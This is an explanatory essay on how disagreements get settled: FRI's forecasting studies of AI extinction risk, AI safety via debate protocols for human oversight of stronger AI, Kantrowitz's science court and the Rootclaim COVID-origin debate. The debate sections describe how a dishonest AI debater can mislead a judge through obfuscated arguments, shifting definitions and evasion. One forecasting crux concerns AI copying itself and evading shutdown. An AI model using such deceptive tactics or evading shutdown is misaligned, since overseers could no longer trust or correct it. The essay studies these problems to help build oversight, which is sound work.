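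Even so, leading supporters of each theory co-authored a paper that reports problems for both. Some of them collaborated again on Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, which describes tests on mice and non-human primates. Relations in the wider field are worse. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes the debate as at times acrimonious, with a particularly low point in 2023.

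### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

People who disagree about whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2100 can't run an experiment to test it, as Kahneman and Hertwig could when they disagreed, so they have to rely on arguments and forecasts of nearer events.

FRI brought such people together from June to October 2022 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters and the rest were experts, including published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study threats to humanity. They forecast first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. FRI gave them incentives both to forecast well and to share persuasive arguments.

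The experts and superforecasters didn't persuade each other much, and they disagreed most about AI. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, including extinction, the medians were 12% for AI experts and 2.13% for superforecasters.

The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, though both sometimes expected much slower progress than occurred. The superforecasters expected an AI to first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up that September found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term AI progress. These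 errors count against both groups' forecasts of how fast AI will improve, but they aren't strong evidence about extinction, since people can agree about the speed of improvement and disagree completely about what AI will then do.

Critics had other explanations for why participants had not persuaded each other. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions. One participant, Peter McCluskey, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and admitted that he had been unprepared to explain why he thought people underrated AI. Another, Damien Laird, said that engagement within teams fell as the tournament went on. FRI designed its next study partly to test these explanations.

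### FRI's collaboration on AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. FRI ran it in April and May 2023. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the earlier tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

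The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or world economic output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Between calls they argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in when the tone became combative. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why this century may be unusually important, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and the funder Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

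| Probability of catastrophe | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly and their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the other side. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, which looks more like persuasion. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4, which was released just before the project began. Only one cited something that sounds like an argument from the debate, about how often other species died out after humans arrived. FRI had no comparison group of similar people who made forecasts without talking to opponents, so it can't tell how much of the five-point drop the collaboration caused.

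### Did they fail to understand each other?

The two groups seem to have understood each other's arguments, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain their disagreement. At the end, FRI asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side, and the lists matched well. The sceptics said that extinction would require many separate things to go wrong, that killing everybody is hard, and that the case for worry is mostly theoretical. The concerned group gave almost the same list when asked to argue for the sceptics. As reasons for concern, both groups mentioned rapid progress, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend (known as alignment), and the commercial pressure on developers to be careless.

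This is good evidence against the simplest version of Alexander's complaint. It would be stronger if each side had marked the other's summaries, but FRI itself judged the match and didn't ask participants whether they felt understood. Some volunteered that the other group had misunderstood them. Of the 11 sceptics, seven were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Six of the concerned group were satisfied with the sceptics and three were dissatisfied.

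The sceptics also did more than twice as much work as the concerned group and had a reading list of the other side's arguments. If either group had too little exposure to the opposing case, it was probably the concerned group.

### Did they expect different things by 2030?

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions, spending about ten minutes of people's time on each, and chose four to study for about an hour each. The table shows some of the results, with the concerned group's median before the slash and the sceptics' after it. The last column is the value of information as a share of the maximum.

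| Event by 2030 | Probability | Forecast of catastrophe if it happens | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 1.35% / 0.90% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 2.43% / 0% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 0.43% / 1.15% |
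| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% | 2.04% / 0% |
| Most people who have studied alignment carefully accept a theoretical solution | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% | 1.51% / 0.01% |
| American economic growth averages 4% a year or more | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% | 0% / 0% |

The concerned group thought it 25 times more likely than the sceptics did that testers would find an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. But this explains little of their disagreement about 2100, because they would still disagree if testers found one. The median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, but only to 1%, while the median concerned participant's would be 25%. Ana and Ben's construction question worked so well because, unlike these groups, they agreed about what each answer would mean.

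This was still one of the best cruxes for narrowing the gap. The median pair of opponents started 22.7 percentage points apart and could expect to be 21.5 points apart once they knew the answer, a reduction of about 5%. Part of that reduction would come from a "no" answer, because several more years of progress without such abilities would somewhat reassure the concerned group.

Several things could explain why the cruxes did so little. Perhaps better ones exist, and FRI has invited readers to suggest them. Perhaps people can't learn much about 2100 from any event before 2030. FRI also asked about one event at a time, so it doesn't know how people would react if several surprising things happened together. And the two sides may picture different events when they read the same question. A worried person who hears that an AI resisted being switched off might imagine it defying a powerful government,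 while a sceptic might imagine something harmless that met the criteria on a technicality.

### Did they disagree about the longer run?

The groups' forecasts were much closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years. The bad outcomes it listed were extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population because of misaligned AI, and human well-being falling below 4 out of 10 because of AI. The concerned group's median probability that at least one of these would happen was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%.

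Both groups also thought there was around a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But when FRI asked by what year AI would have replaced humans as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics' median answer was 2450 and the other group's was 2045. One sceptic said their view of the danger would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

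Timing therefore explains a good deal of the gap, but I would be careful with the word "agreement" here.

The 40% and 30% are each totals over several quite different outcomes, and the groups spread them differently over time. Nobody will be around to score the forecasts, and many participants on both sides said that such long-range forecasts should be treated with humility.

The agreement may matter more for policy. Several sceptics thought even their own low estimates were alarmingly high, and one argued that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance.

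### Worldviews and trusted peers

Rosenberg and colleagues think part of the remaining disagreement has little to do with AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that many large mammals died out after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. They also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments.

Sceptics broke the question down into the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. Either list can make its outcome look unlikely, as Silver's six stages did for Trump. Yael, a participant in the concerned group, wrote down both arguments.

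The evidence for this explanation comes from reading what people wrote. FRI didn't measure anyone's worldview separately, so "worldview" could be a name for whatever the other explanations don't account for. FRI would like to see whether the same people also differ over long theoretical arguments in unrelated debates, which would be a better test.

The study offers some quantitative evidence of social deference. Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, each group's most informative one was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would learn nothing if alignment researchers changed their minds. The concerned group would learn something if superforecasters did, but much less than if alignment researchers did. In its summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that this is probably not mere conformity, since people whose judgment one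 trusts are likely to change their minds only when they have learned something surprising. The study can't separate conformity from that kind of trust. Whatever the motive, if each side trusts only its own authorities, an argument from the other side has to persuade those authorities before it can persuade many of their followers.

### Objections to the study

FRI chose people because they disagreed, so its medians don't show what forecasters or AI researchers in general believe. The selection also made persuasion harder, because the sceptics had already taken part in one tournament about these risks without becoming worried, and FRI left out people with intermediate views. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended or approved many of the concerned participants. FRI says it wanted people who could argue the case for concern well, because critics had said that the earlier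 tournament lacked them.

Other objections concern the wording. A reader of the institute's summary thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome, and found the focus on extinction misleading. FRI had also asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, with medians of 32% and 1%, so a looser definition narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The same reader asked whether AI would have "displaced" humans if people followed the advice of AI systems that served them well. This objection is stronger, and the ambiguity makes the 405-year difference between the groups' dates hard to interpret.

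The crux about AI copying itself has a similar problem. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, argued that one of the crux's conditions would be far harder to meet than the others for a model that runs on specialised hardware. FRI asked two slightly different versions of the question, one to be forecast in ten minutes and the other in an hour. The concerned group's median probability was 40% on the ten-minute version and 25% on the hour-long one. That difference is large compared with the effects FRI was trying to measure.

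With 11 people in a group, the median is a single person's forecast. FRI kept the study small so that participants could get to know each other's arguments. It reports that a few of the top cruxes stayed near the top after it allowed for chance, but most of the ranking was less stable.

Most of the questions resolve in 2030, when researchers can score both groups on the same short-term forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much a good score should count in favour of a group's forecast for 2100. They could have asked participants to say in advance, as Kahneman's protocol requires, how much they would change their own forecasts for 2100 if the other group forecast 2030 better.

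## How debate lets a judge check a large argument by one path

Unlike Kahneman's arbiter, who collected the data, the judge of a debate has to decide who is right, and usually knows less about the subject than either side. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way for such a judge to reach the right answer anyway, so that people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Developers would train two systems to argue against each other, and a human would pick the winner. Irving and his colleagues also hoped to learn how well this works by having human experts debate in front of people who know less.

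The procedure is close to the one Christiano described for Ana, Ben and Judy, except that Ana and Ben are now trying to win and one of them may be lying. Ana supports her answer with sub-claims. Ben picks the one he thinks is false, Ana supports that one with further sub-claims, and they continue until Judy can check a claim for herself.

### One price out of 243

Suppose Ana claims that the parts for a fusion reactor cost at most $2 billion at catalogue prices, and Ben says they cost more. Judy knows nothing about reactors, but she can read a catalogue. Ana allows $900 million for the magnets, $600 million for the vessel and $500 million for everything else. If the total is over $2 billion, at least one of these limits must be too low. Ben picks the magnets, and Ana divides the $900 million among three groups of magnet parts. After five rounds they reach a set of clamps for which Ana allowed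 $8 million, and Judy looks up the price. Ben wins the whole debate if the clamps cost more than that, and Ana wins if they don't.

Three choices in each of five rounds lead to 3⁵, or 243, possible items. Judy checks the price of one item and does five short sums to make sure Ana's limits add up. With ten rounds there would be 59,049 items, and Judy would check one price and do ten sums.

Checking one price can be enough because Ben chose it. The price of a randomly picked item would probably be correct even if Ana's total were wrong. But Ben knows the prices and needs only one wrong one to win, so if the price he ends up at is correct, the others probably are too. Irving and colleagues compare Judy to an amateur watching two professionals play the board game Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

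"AI Safety via Debate" also gives a more everyday example. Ana recommends that Judy vacation in Alaska, and Ben says Bali is better. Ana objects that Judy's passport won't arrive in time, and Ben replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one of them has no answer left. Neither has to list all the advantages of both places, and Ana loses if she changes her answer to Hawaii. Ben also needs to refute only one of Ana's points, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for leaving any point unanswered.

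### The complexity result

Irving and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised debate using complexity theory, which classifies questions by the time and memory a computer needs to answer them. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without help, this judge can answer only fairly easy questions. With one adviser to propose solutions, it can also answer questions whose solutions are easy to check, such as Sudoku puzzles. With two opponents who take turns, it can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it took. PSPACE is thought to be much larger than the class of questions the judge can answer with one adviser.

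In symbols, Ana can win a debate about a question q if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …).

H is the judge's verdict, and the x's are the statements Ana and Ben make in turn. The formula means that Ana has an opening statement such that, whatever Ben replies, she has a second statement, and so on until the judge agrees with her.

Suppose Ana and Ben are debating how many prime numbers there are below 1,000. There are 168, of which 95 are below 500. If Ana says 169 and gives the correct count for the lower half, she has to claim 74 for the upper half, which has 73. Ben picks the upper half, Ana gives a count for each half of that, and they continue this way until, after about ten rounds, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime. For numbers up to a billion, they would need about 30 rounds.

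The theorem assumes that Ana and Ben have unlimited computing power and argue perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call it only an analogy to debates with human judges.

Under similar assumptions, the judge has to read very little of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a debate in which Ana writes out every step of a calculation and Ben names a step that is wrong. If there are about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Ben means and three more bits to check it. This saves the judge time, but Ana still has to write out every step.

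### Four premises

With a human judge, the argument for debate rests on these premises:

1. If Ana's conclusion is false, at least one of her sub-claims is false.
2. Ben can find a false one.
3. Judy can recognise the false claim at the bottom.
4. Lying is harder than refuting a lie.

All four hold for the parts list, but disputes between experts put more strain on them.

A false conclusion can rest on sub-claims that are all true. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI had people debate puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One person defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports that the dishonest debater often broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made only true claims. Ben therefore has to be able to attack the breakdown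 itself, which a later version of the rules allowed. Even then, Judy may miss the gap, as Ought's judges did with the film review.

Forecasts have the same problem. Irving and colleagues point out that if a process involves chance, a dishonest debater can describe a sequence of events whose steps are each plausible but whose outcome is extremely unlikely. Ana could tell such a story about fusion, and Ben would find no false step in it. A judge wouldn't have found an obviously false sub-claim in FRI's study of AI risk either, where even one of the best cruxes would have closed only about 5% of the gap. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They aren't sure this works when the pieces of evidence can't simply be added together.

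Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and Ana says 98% while Ben says 99.99%. If Judy always favors whoever was closer to the outcome, Ben wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore use a logarithmic score in *Debate update*. Ben then scores 0.03 bits more than Ana when the claim is true and 7.6 bits less when it is false, so exaggerating lowers his average score.

Whether Judy can recognise a false claim depends on the kind of claim the debate ends on. She can check a price, and some logical steps even without knowing what the words in them mean. But much of what experts know comes from experience, and they may be unable to reduce it to steps a layperson could verify. In the consciousness experiment, a judge could have checked whether the prefrontal cortex responded when the image disappeared, but it would have been harder to check whether the global workspace theory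 requires that response. Judy may also have belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges or training them, but say only experiments can show whether people judge well enough.

They also say that only experiments can show whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. OpenAI's early results were discouraging. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer over 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In free-form debates, even very smart and motivated judges who spent around an hour weren't reliable. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject by asking new ones. Barnes and colleagues responded with stricter rules. Each side had to make two to four short claims, the other side objected to some of them, and the next round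 was about one disputed objection.

### Cross-examination

Under the stricter rules, a debater could still cheat by changing what a word means. Suppose the magnets' cooling equipment costs $200 million, and none of Ana's limits includes it. If Ben challenges the magnets, she says cooling belongs under "everything else". If he challenges "everything else", she says it belongs with the magnets. Each limit is correct under the definition she gives at the time, but the total is too low.

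Barnes and colleagues address this with cross-examination. Ben may question a copy of Ana saved when she made the claim, so the copy doesn't know which limit he went on to challenge. He asks whether the magnets include their cooling. If the copy says yes, he attacks the limit for magnets, and if it says no, he attacks the limit for everything else. If different copies give different answers, he shows Judy the contradiction.

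Developers can save a copy of an AI system but not of a person, so Barnes and colleagues suggest that people debate in teams of two. A teammate who has seen the debate only up to the original claim answers for Ana, which gives her a reason to write down what she means in advance.

In the idealised theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class of questions whose answers have proofs that a computer could check step by step, though the proofs may be astronomically long. The researchers thought cross-examination also seemed to help in practice. But it doesn't help Ben if Ana's definitions are clear and he can't find her mistake.

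### Obfuscated arguments

An expert can know that a conclusion is wrong without knowing where the argument for it fails. A physicist who sees a complicated design for a perpetual motion machine knows that it won't work, but may need weeks to find the error. Barnes and Christiano realised in 2020 that a dishonest debater can create this situation on purpose by making what they call an obfuscated argument.

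Suppose exactly one of the 243 items on Ana's list is wrong, and neither she nor Ben knows which. Even if Ben has good reason to think the total is too low, perhaps because similar reactors cost far more, he can only guess which item to attack. He has a one-in-three chance of staying on the right path in each round, so his chance of reaching the wrong item is 1 in 243. If he misses it, Judy finds a correct price and declares Ana the winner.

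Ben can tell Judy that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest Ben could say the same about a list with no mistakes. Judy sees a long argument in both cases, and any item she checks is almost certainly correct.

A simple example comes from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time. Ana can claim that it has no factors below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but if Ben knew which, he'd be well on the way to factoring the number. (Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, because the honest argument is so much shorter.)

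They also give a recipe for hiding a mistake in a logical argument. To defend a false claim F, Ana picks some claim A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

The first assertion is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. Ana can then split each assertion in two in a similar way, always leaving exactly one false claim at the lowest level. After eight rounds, the false claim is one of 256 claims.

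Obfuscated arguments can also be built outside formal logic. Barnes and Christiano say they could construct them for all the physics puzzles they were studying, though they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Their honest arguments looked worryingly similar to the obfuscated ones. Two of the honest arguments already contained about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and the largest disagreement over a bottom-level claim was between about 100% and 96% confidence. Judges often needed to be at least 99% confident in a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

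This undermines the premise that Ben can find a false sub-claim, so the PSPACE theorem gives much less reason for hope about debate. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if random checks would reveal when it is wrong. The argument must therefore be short, or robust enough that its conclusion is false only if many of its sub-claims are false.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) takes the first of these routes. It proves that the side arguing for the right answer has the higher expected payoff, even with limited computing power. But Ana has to write out her whole argument in a form Judy could check. She can do this for 243 prices, but not for an argument with billions of steps.

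### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) instead relies on robust arguments. The protocol's first published version, from June 2025, had an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

Ben, the estimator, no longer has to find the false sub-claim. He only says how likely each one is, and Ana, the prover, has to show that his probabilities are wrong:

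1. Ana says whether the main claim is true, and Ben gives a probability that it is. A computer makes a random draw using Ben's probability, and Ana earns a small reward if the result matches her answer.
2. Ana says whether Ben's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Ben gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on each other.
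4. The computer draws a set of answers from these probabilities and works out what they imply about the claim that Ana split. If the result is higher or lower than Ben's earlier probability in the way Ana predicted, she gains points and he loses as many. If it differs the other way, she loses points to him.
5. Ana picks a sub-claim, and they return to step 2.
6. At the bottom, they use Judy's verdict in place of the computer's draw.

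The stakes rise in each round, so that whatever Ana wins by catching Ben in a mistake outweighs her earlier losses.

Suppose again that one of the 243 items is wrong and nobody knows which. Ben says that the main claim is certainly false, and that exactly one of its three sub-claims is false, with equal chances for each. He divides the chance of error equally at each level below, so each item at the bottom gets a 242/243 chance of being correct. If Ana bets that this is too low, she will be right 242 times out of 243, but she gains only 1/243 of a point each time. The one time she is wrong, she loses 242/243 of a point. On average she gains nothing, because she doesn't know where the mistake is either.

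Unfortunately, a dishonest Ben can give the same probabilities when all 243 items are correct. An honest Ana will then win her bet every time, but only by 1/243 of a point, so it would take hundreds of debates for the advantage of honesty to show.

The protocol is therefore useful mainly for arguments in which a few mistakes don't change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split ρ-stable (ρ is the Greek letter rho) if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each sub-answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. If the conclusion requires all of the sub-claims to be true, ρ is the number of sub-claims, which is 3 in each round of Ana's parts list.

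But ρ can be much smaller than the number of sub-claims. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Ana concludes that most studies support the drug. For her conclusion to be wrong, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favorable ones, would have to be wrong. So her conclusion is certain to be wrong only if the favorable studies have, on average, at least a 25% chance of being wrong. This makes ρ equal to 4, however many studies there are.

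Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Ana can answer all of the sub-claims and her splits are stable, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points by being honest, whatever Ben does, where d is the number of rounds. They also prove that for any strategy Ana uses, Ben has a strategy that limits her average reward to roughly that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly. He needs only moderately more computing power than she does. Ana therefore does best by answering correctly. This second guarantee holds even if judges don't know whether her argument is stable.

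The guarantee about Ben holds only on average over many questions, so Ana might still get away with a false answer to a particular one. Ben's strategy also depends on Ana's. The proof shows that a suitable strategy exists, but its method for constructing one requires already knowing the right answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds it. Ben must also give a probability to every combination of sub-answers, and there are eight combinations for three sub-claims but over 10²⁹ for 99.

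The protocol also rejects true conclusions if Ana can't find a stable argument for them. A mathematical proof, for example, can be unstable because one wrong line can invalidate it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts of an argument and using their protocol for the rest.

### Checking at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun et al., 2026) describes a simpler protocol that avoids several of these limits. Ana splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Ben then calculates ρ, which measures how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Ana loses immediately. Otherwise Ben picks a sub-claim at random, and they repeat the process on it until they reach one that Judy can check.

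For example, Ana might say that 66 of 99 papers support a statistical assumption, and that the majority should decide. If the majority doesn't support it, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so a random pick from them will hit a false sub-claim at least a quarter of the time. If she had said that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, Ben could object that one mistake would overturn her conclusion, and she would lose.

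For other ways of combining sub-claims, Ben must work out how often to pick each one. He assigns weights so that any set of mistakes that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, while keeping the sum of all the weights as small as possible. This smallest sum is the fractional block sensitivity, which equals ρ. Ben then picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights. If Ana's conclusion is false, the false sub-claims have a total weight of at least 1, so he picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d rounds, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

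This doesn't help with the parts list. Each sub-claim gets a weight of 1, ρ is 3, and Ben catches a single wrong price once in 243 debates. A 99% chance of catching it would take about 1,100 debates, and Judy could check all 243 prices sooner than that. By contrast, an argument with five rounds, 99 sub-claims in each, and two-thirds majorities throughout has about 9.5 billion end points, but with ρ at about 4, roughly 4,700 debates are enough for the same 99% chance.

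Li and colleagues prove that their guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Honesty is also the best strategy for each side, whatever the other does. Finally, they prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's verdicts without examining how they reach them. If ρ is at least some value in every round of an argument, any such protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ verdicts to find a mistake reliably.

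Ben doesn't need to know anything about the subject to follow this protocol, since he only has to understand how the argument fits together. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could do better by using what he knows. I expect this to matter for human experts, who often have some idea of where an opponent's argument is weak.

Two professors might manage a single round of debate, but not 4,700 debates. If Ana's claim rests on a two-thirds majority of papers, an ordinary review panel could check 16 of the favorable ones at random and have about a 99% chance of exposing a false majority.

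None of the theorems shows that human judges will reach the truth, because all of them assume the judge's verdict at the bottom of the path is correct. If Judy is consistently wrong about some kind of claim, even an honest debater has to give the answers she would accept. The proofs also don't show that she can follow the rules or resist a confident liar.

Li and colleagues also assume that everyone agrees in advance on how the sub-claims combine into a conclusion. In the dispute about AI progress, Kokotajlo's and Narayanan's camps could agree on every benchmark score and still disagree about how much they can infer about real work from those scores. They would have to settle that disagreement before Ben could calculate ρ.

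## Whether judges of debates reach the right answer

A judge's verdict in a debate is good only if it is true. An adjudicated debate can look much like a persuasion contest, but a persuasion contest rewards performance. University of Virginia's *The Jefferson Society crowns winners of the first Martin Skeptical Debate* describes one in which two students argued that AI will significantly increase biological risk within five years. They won $4,000 for making the most convincing case, whether or not they were right. Adjudication also differs from mediation, which helps two sides find terms they can both accept. Those terms may work well even if they rest on a factual mistake.

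People usually ask for a judge because they don't know the answer, so it's hard to check whether judges of real disputes are right. Experimenters can check because they choose questions they already know the answers to, but those questions may be quite unlike the ones experts argue about.

### The science court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a court for disputed scientific facts that matter to public policy. A presidential task force took up the idea in 1976. The court would not recommend any action. As Kantrowitz (1977), in *Science Court Experiment*, explained, its purpose was to establish the facts so that nonscientists could make informed decisions. It would work roughly like this:

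1. Each side has a case manager, who submits statements of scientific fact.
2. The judges make sure that the statements contain no value preferences.
3. Each case manager accepts or challenges the other's statements.
4. They argue about the challenged statements in public, while a chief judge with a legal adviser enforces the rules.
5. The court publishes the statements both sides accept and the judges' opinions on the others. It also says where nobody knows enough to decide, and suggests research.

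According to Banks's (1980) review of the proposal's history, the task force wanted judges from disciplines adjacent to the dispute but not involved in it. For a dispute about fusion, they might be metallurgists or engineers who build other kinds of power station. They could follow the evidence, and their careers would not depend on the answer.

Kantrowitz tried to arrange a major public test of the court, but no full-scale test took place, so there is no record to show whether the judges would have been right. Opponents called the court unworkable and thought that, if it did work, it would interfere with both science and politics.

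Facts and values were also hard to separate. Garfield, in *Contemplating a Science Court*, suggested that the court might rule on whether the Reagan administration's planned missile defence was technically feasible and leave aside the political and moral questions. But suppose the experts agree that the system would stop 900 of 1,000 warheads. That would be useless for protecting cities but might be good enough for protecting missile silos, so the judges can't call the system feasible without deciding what it is for. They could avoid this by ruling on how many warheads it would stop instead.

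Judges also make a value judgment when they declare an uncertain claim to be fact. If there is an 80% chance that a chemical causes cancer, a judge who calls this established has decided that it is worse to permit a dangerous chemical than to ban a safe one. The court could instead publish the 80% and leave that choice to legislators. It would still have to choose which facts to examine, and it would help one side if it ruled on what a power station will cost but never on who will breathe its smoke.

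### The Rootclaim debate

Two private citizens later paid for their own adjudication. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, runs Rootclaim, a project that gives each piece of evidence a number and combines the numbers using Bayes' rule. Rootclaim concluded that COVID-19 probably came from a laboratory in Wuhan. Wilf offered to bet on this and other conclusions, and Rootclaim's terms required each side to put $100,000 in escrow. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student who had never debated before, accepted. The fullest account is Scott Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander received $1,000 for holding the stakes.

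The two sides agreed on two judges. Will van Treuren is a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer is a mathematician with experience in virology. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The debate took place over three video sessions, on the early cases, the genetics of the virus, and how to combine the evidence. In each session, the debaters presented their arguments and then spent three hours answering questions from the judges and each other.

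Miller's main evidence was that the first confirmed patient worked at Wuhan's Huanan market, where one shop sold raccoon dogs, which can carry coronaviruses. About half the first 40 patients also had links to the market. Wilf thought it would be a suspicious coincidence for a natural outbreak to begin in a city with a major coronavirus laboratory. His side also pointed to the virus's furin cleavage site, which helps it infect human airways and is missing from its known close relatives.

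Having an opponent present changed what the judges heard. Wilf cited a Mr. Chen, who had no link to the market. Chen had supposedly fallen ill on December 8, before any market vendor. Miller replied that Chen had gone to hospital that day for dental problems and caught COVID there on December 16. Wilf answered that Miller's account relied on an anonymous interview, and that whoever infected Chen must have been ill before him. A judge who had listened only to Wilf would probably have counted Chen as the earliest case.

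Both judges decided for Miller. Before the debate, Miller estimated that each judge had a 20% chance of voting for a laboratory origin, or a 4% chance that both would if their votes were independent. But both judges heard the same debate, so anything misleading in it could have misled them both. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would have been.

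Alexander put everyone's estimates into one table. The version below shows each person's overall odds and how strongly they thought the location of the first known cases favored a natural origin. The last column gives the overall odds recalculated with Wilf's figure for that evidence and everything else unchanged.

| | Overall odds | First cases at the market | Overall odds with Wilf's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
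| Wilf | 530 to 1 for a laboratory | 2 to 1 for nature | 530 to 1 for a laboratory |
| Stansifer (judge) | 1,300 to 1 for nature | 2,000 to 1 for nature | 1.3 to 1 for nature |
| Van Treuren (judge) | 290 to 1 for nature | 1,000 to 1 for nature | 1.8 to 1 for a laboratory |
| Alexander | 17 to 1 for nature | 500 to 1 for nature | 15 to 1 for a laboratory |
| Daniel Filan (viewer) | 25 to 1 for nature | 330 to 1 for nature | 7 to 1 for a laboratory |

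(Miller's own numbers came to about 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 for nature. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander apologises for taking them too seriously. Miller had been mocking a figure of 700 million to one that Wilf mentioned during the debate.)

The market is a crux for everyone in the table. Miller argued that about one in 10,000 of the city's residents worked there, so a laboratory outbreak that surfaced at random would have a one in 10,000 chance of surfacing there. Wilf replied that a busy market isn't a random place, and that the chance must be over 1%. He added that the evidence favors a natural origin only to the extent that a natural outbreak was more likely than a laboratory one to surface there, and he put the chance for a natural outbreak below 3%. With 3% and 1%, the evidence favors a natural origin by only 3 to 1. If a natural outbreak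 were almost certain to surface at such a market, and Miller were right about laboratories, the ratio would be nearly 10,000 to 1.

### The loser's objections

Wilf thought the judges had made mathematical mistakes. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (Wilf, 2024), he says he had toned down his own numbers to allow for error, while Miller had not. He thinks that when the judges couldn't tell who was right, they settled on "some average of the two", which favored whoever had given more extreme numbers.

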